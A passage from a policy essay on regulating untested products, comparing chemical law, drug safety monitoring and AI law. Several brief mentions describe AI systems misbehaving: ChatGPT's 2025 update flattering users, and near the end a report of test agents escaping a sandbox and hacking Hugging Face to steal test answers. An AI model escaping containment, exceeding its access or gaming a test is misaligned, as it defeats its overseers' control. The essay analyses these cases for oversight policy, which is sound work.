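The trade group argued that the EPA must show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not, and must document actual cases of exposure. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both arguments in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). The agency needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that workers were exposed to the acid and that the acid was toxic enough, at that level of exposure, to present an unreasonable risk. The agency could infer exposure from how companies made and used the acid, and even a single exposure could be enough. It still needed more than a hunch, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1988).

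The court relied on a difference in the statute's wording. The EPA could demand tests for a chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk, but could restrict only one that "presents or will present" such a risk. It is sensible for any rule triggered by evidence to require less evidence for testing than for restriction, because a mistaken order to test costs a company far less than a mistaken ban.

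Other courts also favored the EPA. In February 1988 another appeals court had ruled that the agency didn't have to show that people were exposed to harmful amounts, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988). Two years later a third largely upheld a test rule for the solvent cumene that relied on the volume route, according to the same publication's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1990).

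So the legal standard was fairly low, and it doesn't explain why the EPA tested so little. One reason was that making a rule for each chemical was slow. A committee of government scientists flagged 2-ethylhexanoic acid in May 1984, the EPA issued its final rule in November 1986, and the last results arrived in June 1988. The other reason was that even a low standard requires some existing evidence. If nobody had studied the acid or anything like it, the EPA would have had no grounds for suspicion, however dangerous the acid was.

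### Test orders after 2016

Congress tried to remove both obstacles in 2016. The EPA can now demand tests by issuing an order, without first making a rule. It also no longer has to suspect a risk in every case, because the U.S. Code lets it require new information that it determines is "necessary" for certain tasks, such as evaluating the risk of a chemical it has made a priority. Congress also changed the default for new chemicals, so a company now has to wait for the EPA's decision and can't go ahead just because 90 days have passed.

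The new power has produced few tests. The EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contains 15 chemicals, fewer than two a year up to the latest order in October 2024, compared with about six a year in the period GAO examined. The count is crude because one order can require many tests, but the reform clearly didn't cause a surge in testing. The EPA's *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* describes preparing an order as "complex and resource-intensive".

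A court ruling then made the preparation more demanding. In March 2022 the EPA ordered makers of the solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane to test whether feeding it to quail affected their reproduction. The agency had found the solvent in water and soil where birds could encounter it, but had no data on long-term harm to birds. A trade group challenged the order and won in the D.C. Circuit in 2024 (*Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*).

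The court held that the EPA must explain why it needs the information, how existing studies led it to that view, and why only an animal test would be sufficient. It must also show that it considered the cost of the tests and whether laboratories are available to run them. The supporting evidence must be in documents the agency has already made public. The EPA had considered several alternatives to animal tests and estimated the cost of the quail study at $288,283, but the court refused to count this material because it was in internal files.

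The EPA won on other points. It didn't have to show that birds encountered the solvent at toxic levels, and it could choose an order over a rule simply because an order was faster. The court wrote that demanding proof of exposure first "reverses the TSCA's allocation of burdens", since the Act makes manufacturers responsible for developing the data. The EPA can therefore fix most of the defects in its order by publishing its reasoning. But each extra explanation takes staff time, and the solvent stays on the market in the meantime. The EPA made the solvent a priority in December 2019 and should have finished evaluating it by June 2023. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Duvall, Carra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency had not published even a draft evaluation by June 2026, and that a court has ordered it to finish by the end of the year.

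Duvall and colleagues, who work at a law firm that advises chemical companies, don't expect another test order until the EPA has reviewed existing studies that companies must submit in 2027. A House draft published in January 2026 would narrow the EPA's testing power, for example by ending its authority to require tests on behalf of other federal agencies (Hill Heat, 2026). But Congress postponed amendments to TSCA as the midterm elections approached, and extended the EPA's authority to charge companies fees only until 11 December, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026). After the elections, Aidala (2026) wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but was unlikely to change much else.

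### Europe's rule of no data, no market

The EPA's most recent test order covered 6:2 FTAc, one of the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell was "a bit surprised" by the choice because substantial data on 6:2 FTAc was already public in Europe, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Issues Fifth Test Order for a PFAS*. European law had required companies to supply data as a condition of selling the chemical.

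That law is REACH, which took effect in 2007. Its central rule is titled "No data, no market". Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. Companies that sell the same substance share their data and file most of it jointly. They must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and from 10 tonnes they must also assess how people can use the substance safely. A company that wants to fill a gap with one of the more elaborate animal tests must first propose the test to the agency, which can prevent needless duplication.

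The agency checks that the file is complete and issues a registration number, which the company needs to sell the substance. It doesn't certify that the substance is safe. REACH shifts the burden of producing evidence to companies without requiring official approval of every product, and a company with a complete file for a new substance can normally start selling it within weeks.

REACH also covered chemicals already on the market, in stages that ended in 2018. By then companies had registered 21,551 substances. Registration doesn't always require new tests, because a file may rely on old studies or on data from a similar substance, and may argue that a test is unnecessary. Even so, the EPA's test rules and orders never came close to this coverage.

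The quality of the files was much less impressive. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency examined 286 registrations in detail and found important safety information missing from 211 of them, or 74%. It had picked files it suspected had gaps, so the share among all registrations was presumably lower. But a broader screening by German federal agencies found that about a third of the files on the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements.

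Companies had a stronger reason to get a registration number than to supply the evidence it was supposed to require. The law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of files in detail, a share the European Union later raised to 20%. A company whose file was found deficient could generally keep selling while it argued with the agency or ran the missing tests. In practice, the rule often let a company sell once it had filed something that looked complete.

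### What it costs to reverse the burden

In 2003 the European Commission forecast that REACH would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over 11 years, or as much as €5.2 billion including costs to the industry's customers. The lower figure works out to about €107,000 for each substance that companies eventually registered. The Commission compared these costs with possible health benefits of €50 billion over 30 years, but that figure depended on an assumption about how much disease the law would prevent.

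An average of €107,000 is prohibitive for a chemical with few customers, though trivial for one sold in very large volumes. Scaling the requirements to tonnage reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. The Commission had expected about 30,000 existing substances to need registration, but companies registered far fewer. Some of the unregistered substances may have been useful products that nobody could afford to document, although the forecast may also have been too high.

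Wallsten and colleagues object to such burdens because people rarely notice the products they never get, and this objection is especially strong when old products are exempt. Before REACH, European companies had to test a new chemical once they sold as little as 10 kilograms a year, while about 100,000 chemicals from before 1981 needed no such tests. A company could avoid the expense by staying with an old chemical, even a worse one. REACH raised the threshold for new chemicals to a tonne a year and brought the old ones under the same rules, so it was stricter overall but put new chemicals at less of a disadvantage.

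American law still has this imbalance. In June 2026 the EPA had a backlog of 571 submissions under its new-chemicals program, and Duvall and colleagues expect it to keep missing its 90-day deadline. In the reviews it completed in the first half of the year, the agency found only 13 new substances or uses unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. It found that the rest might present one, so it had to put them under an order. At a Senate hearing in March, Republicans and industry representatives called the restrictions burdensome, while Democrats said the agency was understaffed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republicans Deride ‘Burdensome’ EPA Chemicals Safety Reviews* (2026).

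Both complaints are plausible, and both stem from the same weakness. If a product can't go on sale until an official has decided about it, the speed of innovation depends on the number of officials. REACH avoids the queue by letting a company proceed once its file is complete, but the agency has to catch bad files afterwards. A drafter has to decide which of these problems the authority is better equipped to handle.

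### Triggers in AI developers' own safety frameworks

Most frontier developers have published frameworks that work like private evidence-triggered rules. In its framework, a company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, describes tests for it, and lists the safeguards it will apply if a model reaches the threshold.

A company's test may show that a model is dangerous, rule the danger out, or leave the matter unclear. If the result is unclear or nobody runs the test, a safeguard that applies only once the danger is shown stays off, while one that applies until the danger is ruled out stays on.

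Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, as it prepared to release Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not say whether the model had crossed its threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so. It therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. On the same day, it released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, without these protections because it could still rule out that this model had crossed the threshold.

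OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company applied its safeguards for high biological risk, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold.

These decisions mattered because the safeguards had drawbacks. When Anthropic's researchers tested filters of this type in early 2025, refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model rose by about 24%. A developer that can avoid such drawbacks by showing that its model is harmless has a reason to run a good test. The EPA created the same incentive when it limited production of a new chemical until it received the data.

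The developer's incentive to test lasts only while a test could rule out the danger. That becomes harder as models learn more biology, and eventually no honest test of a leading model will do it. The safeguards then stay on permanently, which may well be right, but the developer no longer gains anything by measuring how large the danger has become. A framework that relies on this default needs another, higher threshold with stricter safeguards, so that the next test can still change which safeguards apply.

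A private rule is also weak because the company that wrote it can change it. Shortly before it applied the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such changes may be reasonable, but a chemical company can't make similar changes to REACH when a test result is unclear.

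### A threshold that expectations can meet

A developer can also let a forecast trigger its rules. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

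A trigger of this kind is attractive when waiting for proof would mean acting too late. It also makes strategic ignorance harder, because a company that skips a test still has to form expectations about its next model to plan its research and raise money. Anthropic made its announcement in a document addressed to investors, and companies can be held legally liable for misleading investors.

But a developer can easily slant a forecast. Two honest teams could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether progress will double, and an outsider would struggle to show that either was wrong. Rapid progress also makes a company that is selling shares look good, so the announcement, like the one about Mythos Preview, is weak evidence of how readily a developer would forecast a danger that makes it look bad.

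A legislature could still use expectations if it required the company to give reasons. The 1988 ruling on 2-ethylhexanoic acid offers a workable standard, because judges can review whether a suspicion has a more-than-theoretical basis without deciding whether it is true. An authority might cite a model's results on related tasks or a similar model's performance, as the EPA cited chemicals with a similar structure. That would not justify a ban, but it would justify requiring a test or keeping a moderate safeguard in place until the test is done.

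### What AI law allows for an untested model

No American law keeps an untested frontier model off the market. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They choose which tests to promise in the framework. A developer that skips a promised test breaks the law and risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but the model can stay on sale. In the worked example, a fine had to exceed $24 million to change the company's decision when the authority caught half of all violations.

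The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, whether or not anyone has shown a danger. Developers don't need approval before release, although since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine a model and restrict its sale. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the Act comes closer to REACH, because a provider will have to assess its system against the legal requirements before selling it. The provider usually won't need an outside examiner. The EU has postponed this part of the Act for many systems.

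China already applies a stricter default to public chatbots, many of which must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The assessment largely covers forbidden political content, so this shows that a government can make AI companies produce test results before release, but not that the results will cover the dangers that matter most elsewhere.

For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, sale under conditions looks like the best starting point. The developer can keep filters on until a good test justifies removing them, so the public doesn't lose the whole product. The conditions have to burden the developer more than the test and its likely consequences would, and someone other than the developer has to decide when the danger has been ruled out. These conditions don't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can strip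 out the safeguards, so the case for requiring data before release is much stronger for such models.

| Default for an unstudied product | What it makes a firm do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sell freely until someone shows harm | Skip any test whose result could hurt it, and leave the authority to find evidence | The authority needs data to demand data, and harmful products stay on sale for years |
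| Sell under conditions until the danger is ruled out | Test, if a good result would lift conditions that cost more than testing | The conditions are too light to matter, no result can lift them, or the firm decides what counts as ruling out |
| No sale without data | File whatever the authority will accept, or drop the product | Firms file poor data if nobody checks, products wait in a queue if officials check everything first, and useful products with few buyers disappear |

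## Requiring firms to keep studying a product after release

Medicines have one of the strictest defaults in law, since a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it. Even so, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that companies eventually withdraw about 4% of approved drugs because of serious harms missed in trials. Regulators have therefore built the most developed system for finding harm after release, called pharmacovigilance. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and regulators can order further studies or search health records themselves.

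### What trials before approval can't see

Companies test a new drug on volunteers mainly to learn whether it works. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist, told senators that a few hundred patients followed for six weeks can show whether a drug relieves arthritis pain, but that measuring its effect on heart attacks often takes thousands of patients and several years. His testimony appears in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004), the record of a hearing on a painkiller that Merck had just withdrawn.

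About 5,000 patients took Vioxx in the trials before its approval, and about 20 million Americans reportedly took it afterwards. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 5,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the trial patients will have it, but about 4,000 of the 20 million will.

Harm from a drug is also hard to detect when it takes the form of a common illness. A doctor will suspect a new pill if a healthy young patient's liver suddenly fails, but has no particular reason to suspect it if a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack. In that case, only a comparison with similar people who didn't take the drug can reveal the harm.

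### Reports of suspected side effects

After approval, regulators rely first on people noticing and reporting problems, but most people who notice a problem don't report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

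A regulator can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor, because the share of cases that go unreported varies too much. In the middle half of the studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%, so 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 cases.

Statisticians get around part of the problem by comparing drugs with one another. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on a new drug, 20 of which mention liver failure, and 500,000 reports on all other drugs, 2,500 of which mention it. Liver failure appears in 2% of the new drug's reports and 0.5% of the rest, a ratio of 4. If doctors under-report every drug equally, the ratio stays the same. A common rule of thumb flags a drug and a reaction as a signal if there are at least three reports of the pair, the ratio is at least 2, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

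However, they don't under-report equally. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* compared reporting delays for the antibiotic telithromycin before and after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, issued an advisory about it. The median delay between a reaction and the report fell from 327.5 days to 16. A surge of reports may therefore reflect publicity as well as harm. A signal is a reason to investigate, but reports alone can rarely establish whether the drug caused the reaction.

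Companies are part of this system too, since many doctors and patients complain to the maker. American law gives drug makers 15 days to pass on any report of a serious reaction not listed on the label. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to mid-2014 and found that 9.9% were late. Companies were late with 11.7% of reports involving a death and 9.3% of the others. According to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, the gap remained after the researchers accounted for the patient's age, sex and other prescriptions.

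That gap is small, and companies may just take longer to check reports of deaths. But the law gives them no extra time for checking, and an editor of the journal that published the research observed that no company had been disciplined for reporting late (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events*). Ma and colleagues suggested sending reports directly to the FDA instead of through the company.

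Makers of medical devices have 30 days to report a problem to the FDA after learning of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarizes a 2025 analysis of 4.4 million of these reports. Companies filed 71% on time and about 14% late, including 9.1% that reached the FDA more than six months after the company learned of the problem. The rest had missing or invalid dates. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies evidently can meet the deadline. The researchers could not tell why the others missed it.

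Both analyses miss the worst behavior, because reports that companies never file aren't in the database. Reporting is still useful for detecting rare and strange reactions, which an alert doctor may notice long before a statistician does, but it is a poor way to find out that a popular painkiller causes heart attacks.

### What Merck knew about Vioxx

Merck designed Vioxx to relieve arthritis pain without the stomach bleeding that older painkillers cause. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who testified at the Senate hearing, had estimated that this bleeding killed 16,500 people a year, so a drug that was gentler on the stomach was valuable.

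Merck's scientists saw a possible problem with Vioxx early. By November 1996 they were discussing whether older painkillers might protect the heart a little by making blood less likely to clot, an effect Vioxx does not have. In early 1997 one of them warned in an email that if a trial barred patients from taking aspirin, those on Vioxx might have more heart attacks, which would "kill the drug". In 1998 a Merck scientist compared Vioxx patients with people who had taken no drug in other Merck trials, and found that women on Vioxx had more than twice the risk of serious heart problems. Singh knew of no occasion when Merck had made this public.

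An FDA reviewer noticed a similar pattern in the data Merck submitted for approval. Of 1,631 patients on Vioxx, 12 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on a placebo. The rate was three times as high, but one more event in the placebo group would have halved that ratio. The reviewer wrote that only a larger database could show whether Vioxx raised the risk, and the FDA approved the drug in May 1999.

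Merck then ran VIGOR, a trial with about 8,000 rheumatoid arthritis patients, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. It was, with about half as many bleeds. But 0.5% of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

Merck completed the trial in March 2000 and argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial couldn't disprove this because it had no placebo group, as taking a placebo would have left patients in pain. FDA reviewers thought naproxen could not account for a fivefold difference. In September 2001 the agency told Merck that its press releases claiming a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" were "simply incomprehensible". The label did not mention the finding until April 2002, 22 months after Merck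 reported it to the FDA. Singh blamed the law, which required the agency to negotiate the label with the company.

A trial designed to test Vioxx's effect on the heart could have settled the argument. Singh testified that a 30,000-patient study announced in November 2001 never started. California Healthline's *New Documents Raise Questions About Merck's Knowledge of Vioxx Risk* describes a planned trial of 20,000 patients with chest pain from heart disease. Merck had contacted outside researchers and written a 70-page protocol, but executives stopped the work in mid-March 2002, days before the researchers planned to submit it to the FDA. Merck said that the patients were at high risk and that it had doubted this was the right study to give a definitive answer. A slide prepared for a meeting of senior executives had given another reason for not studying the heart risk: "At present, there is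 no compelling marketing need for such a study."

This looks like strategic ignorance, though Merck did gather some evidence. It was running long placebo-controlled trials to win approval for new uses of Vioxx, and it had independent experts judge every suspected heart problem in them. One trial, APPROVe, tested whether Vioxx could prevent precancerous growths in the colon. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* reports that 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had serious clotting events, a difference that emerged only after 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004. Three weeks earlier, according to *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, it had sent Australian doctors a fax reassuring them about the drug's heart safety.

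So the company found the harm in a trial that it had a commercial reason to run. The cancelled heart trial would have produced data by March 2004, perhaps only six months sooner. It mattered more that nobody started such a trial in 1999 or 2000, when the FDA's reviewer and then VIGOR's results had given good reason to.

### The toll and Merck's defense

David Graham, an epidemiologist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, worked for nearly three years with the health system Kaiser Permanente to search its patients' records. Compared with users of a rival drug, Celebrex, patients on high doses of Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and patients on low doses had 1.5 times the risk. The study's report estimated nearly 28,000 extra cases in the United States. Graham thought this was far too low. He told the Senate Finance Committee that, based on the risks in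 Merck's own trials, there were 88,000 to 139,000 extra cases, of which 30% to 40% were probably fatal.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events* mentions a possible worldwide toll of 1.3 million. That figure is probably much too high, because it applies the risk in APPROVe to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug for much less than 18 months. Any of these estimates would still make Vioxx one of the worst drug disasters on record.

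Merck has always denied wrongdoing. Heinley (2006), in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, wrote for the company that its marketing gave balanced and accurate information about risks. Merck's lawyer Ted Mayer responded to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007) by Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, who had all consulted for people suing Merck. He pointed out that about 60 randomized trials before approval had shown no statistically significant increase in clotting events, that Merck had publicly presented additional VIGOR data in February 2001, and that juries had so far sided with the company in more than two-thirds of cases.

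The point about the early trials is weak, since trials that small would probably have shown no significant increase even if the drug was harmful. Merck's readiness to monitor patients' hearts in its later trials is a better defense. The jury record was less reassuring by the end of 2007, when Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American claims without admitting fault.

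Outsiders might have seen the danger of Vioxx sooner with access to the data. A 2009 pooled analysis of Merck's placebo-controlled trials found that by June 2001 they already showed a 35% higher risk of a cardiovascular event or death, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM: Vioxx should have been pulled from shelves earlier*. Merck disputed the analysis. Independent investigators did not have access to all the trials at the time, according to ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*.

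### Should the approvers also do the monitoring?

Graham blamed the FDA as much as Merck. The Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, also decided what to do about the drug afterwards, and his own office could only try to persuade that office to act. He testified that managers pressed him to change his conclusion that nobody should take high doses. One justified this by noting that the agency was "not contemplating" such a warning. Graham's explanation was that people who have declared a drug safe find it hard to accept that they were wrong. Senator Charles Grassley and Singh both called for an independent office of drug safety, and Grassley later co-sponsored a bill to create one.

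The FDA's Sandra Kweder gave a different account at the same hearing. She said that colleagues had questioned the study's methods and pointed out that the label already advised against long-term use of high doses, and that Graham had revised his conclusions voluntarily. She also argued that the people who monitor a drug need to work closely with those who reviewed it.

The main argument against separating the office that monitors approved drugs from the one that approves them is that the reviewers know the drug best, and somebody has to weigh its harms against its benefits. An office that worried only about heart attacks might have ignored the thousands of deaths from stomach bleeding that drugs like Vioxx were meant to prevent. Officials whose only job is to find harm may also be too quick to withdraw useful drugs. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health,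 recommended that the two offices share authority over approved drugs, and Congress never created a separate agency.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should decide whether to withdraw a product, but in the Vioxx case it mattered just as much who could investigate. A monitoring office can have its own budget, the power to demand data and the right to publish without permission, while a joint body decides what to do about the findings. A government that both promotes and regulates AI would do well to copy that arrangement, since its officials will be at least as reluctant to find fault with a model they have cleared as drug regulators are with a drug they have approved.

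### Studies that the FDA orders

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to make a company run studies of an approved drug to assess a known serious risk, investigate signs of a serious risk, or look for unexpected risks. Before then, including when Vioxx was on the market, the agency could usually only ask the company to promise in writing to do a study.

In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues traced what had happened to 614 studies from 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, 54% were complete, 25% were delayed or still in progress, and 20% had not started. The Rheumatologist gives an example from their work. The FDA wanted to know whether Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, affected the heart, and gave the maker more than a year just to submit a plan. By July 2017, the maker had apparently still not submitted the final version.

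Mezher (2017) reported in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* that the FDA objected that 88% of its required studies were on schedule. The agency also complained that Woloshin's group had mixed required studies with voluntary ones and had counted as "not started" some that had begun and later ended. These criticisms are fair, but the FDA's percentage can also make progress look better than it is, because the agency counts a study as on schedule even if it isn't due to begin for three years.

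The newest official count, in the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, is less favorable. At the end of September 2024, 1,636 required studies were open, and 30% were off schedule. Of the 316 studies the FDA had ordered in the 2018 fiscal year, companies had fulfilled 35%. Another 24% were delayed, and the FDA had released companies from 20%, for example because the study was no longer feasible. The open studies differ considerably depending on why the FDA required them.

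| Why the FDA required the study | Open studies | Off schedule |
|---|---|---|
| To confirm the benefit of a drug approved early on preliminary evidence | 113 | 17% |
| To investigate a safety risk | 885 | 25% |
| To test the drug in children | 620 | 41% |

Companies fall behind least often on studies to confirm a drug's benefit, perhaps because they can lose the drug's approval if they don't confirm it. Incentives are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since recruiting enough participants is also harder for trials in children.

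The FDA has two penalties for a late safety study, one too small and the other too large. It can fine the company, but the maximum for a continuing violation is $10 million, about a day and a half of Vioxx sales in 2003, and by 2017 it had not fined anyone under the 2007 law. It can also treat the drug as illegal to sell, but that would hurt patients who rely on it. A better penalty would grow with the delay and reduce the company's sales without cutting off existing users. Singh proposed approving doubtful drugs only for a limited time and requiring the company to complete its safety studies in that time. An AI law could bar a developer whose study is late from enrolling new users, or from offering the feature in question to minors, until it submits the study.

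### Sentinel and the search of health records

The 2007 law also required the FDA to build its own system for searching health records, which became Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own data and convert it to a common format. The FDA sends them a program that counts, for example, how many new users of a drug went to hospital with bleeding within six months, and how many users of an older drug did. They run the program on their own computers and usually return only totals.

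The FDA can search Sentinel without waiting for anyone to suspect a drug or for a company to cooperate. By law, it can order a study only after finding that reports and Sentinel would not be enough.

An early test involved dabigatran, a blood thinner that reached the American market in 2010 and soon drew many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 the FDA reported that a search of Sentinel's pilot version had found more bleeding among new users of warfarin, an older blood thinner, than among new users of dabigatran. The earlier reports had probably reflected how closely doctors were watching the new drug. But the search did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. In 2014 a more careful FDA study of Medicare records confirmed that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin, but found that it caused more in the stomach and gut.

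Searching insurance records is quicker and cheaper than running a trial, but it can mislead because the records rarely show who smokes or who takes aspirin bought without a prescription, both of which affect the heart. In 2004 Kweder gave this as the reason the FDA had preferred to wait for Merck's placebo trials. While it waited, roughly two million people were taking the drug. A regulator that can act only on the best kind of evidence is likely to act late if that evidence takes years to collect.

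### Monitoring a product that keeps changing

A drug has a known dose and a formula that stays the same for decades, so a three-year study still describes the drug patients are taking when it ends. AI developers replace their models several times a year and adjust them in between, so a safety study of one version may be out of date by the time it is published. A legal duty to keep studying the product would work better if it covered the service and its lasting features, such as memory of past conversations or a companion persona, and carried over to each new version.

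One advantage of constant change is that a developer can give a new version to a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves within weeks. Merck needed years and a large budget to make the same kind of comparison with pills. Developers already run such experiments, mostly to see which version people prefer.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and began withdrawing it three days later after complaints. OpenAI's experiment had measured the wrong outcome. The company explained that users in its comparison had seemed to like the new version and that it had no specific test for flattery before release.

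Sentinel works because insurers hold records of both prescriptions and diagnoses. Nobody holds both kinds of record for AI, since usage logs don't show what happened to a person after a conversation, and hospital records of a suicide attempt or psychotic episode don't include the months of conversation before it. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to link their chat history to their medical records, but volunteers may differ from the people at greatest risk.

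In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that was more than a million people a week. The estimate shows that a developer can search its logs for a serious problem, but not whether the chatbot made anyone worse. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, so a useful figure would compare different versions of the chatbot, or similar people who do and don't use it. Only OpenAI could compare versions, and no law required it to make either comparison.

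### What AI laws require after release

The European Union has written the clearest duty into law. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, but the duty won't apply to many of these systems until December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise from use, but the Act doesn't specify how to study them. A voluntary code mentions monitoring after release, and most leading American developers have signed it.

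South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest systems to manage risks throughout each system's life and to monitor for safety incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law does not expressly require them to study how their models affect the public.

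A separate California law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, comes closer to requiring companies to answer a specific question. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A low number could mean that few users were in distress or that the chatbot failed to detect it, and the law doesn't require the evidence needed to tell which.

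None of these laws gives an authority a routine way to order a particular study by a particular date, like the one the FDA has for drugs. They also don't set up a regular official search of usage data.

### What an official search of usage data would need

An authority could copy Sentinel's design. It would write a query, and the developer would run it on its own servers and send back only the totals. For example, the authority might ask how often users under 18 discussed suicide with a chatbot after midnight, and whether the rate changed when the developer introduced a new model.

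Such a search would not have to be very good to change a company's incentives. In the worked example, the company would prefer to find the problem first if the chance of outside detection rose from 0.2 to above 0.44. A search that independently caught a little over 30% of harms would raise it that far.

The law would have to set record-keeping rules in advance, because developers delete some logs within weeks and promise certain business customers to keep none. Developers would have to store at least a random sample of logs for a minimum period, record which version produced each answer, and label conversations in a common way so that the authority could compare companies. Because the developer runs the search, the authority would also need a way to detect omissions. It could hold scripted conversations through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer, and check whether the developer's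 totals include them.

Privacy is the most serious objection. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and a government able to search those conversations could look for dissidents or undocumented immigrants as easily as for suicidal teenagers. Removing names gives limited protection, since users type in their own names, employers and illnesses. Storing conversations longer also leaves more for thieves to steal and courts to demand. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations stripped of identifying details.

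These dangers are a reason to limit the search tightly. The statute could forbid the authority to receive any conversations, or any totals small enough to identify an individual. It could also bar other agencies from using the system and require the authority to publish every question it asks. European data protection law would also require a clear legal basis and no more data than is needed to answer the question, particularly where the conversations concern health. Under those limits the authority would learn much less than the developer can already learn by reading its own logs, but enough to know when to order a proper study.

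No such system can cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no logs. For those models, an authority would have to depend on surveys, hospital studies and reports from people who notice harm, with all the gaps that Hazell and Shakir found.

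## Writing incident-reporting duties that firms have reason to obey

A search of usage data can show how common a problem is, but an authority also needs to know about individual events, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's servers. For these it usually relies on incident reports, which developers typically have to write when a system causes, or nearly causes, a defined kind of harm.

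On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack. The models were running without the usual safety filters in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the American state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this.

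### What counts as an incident

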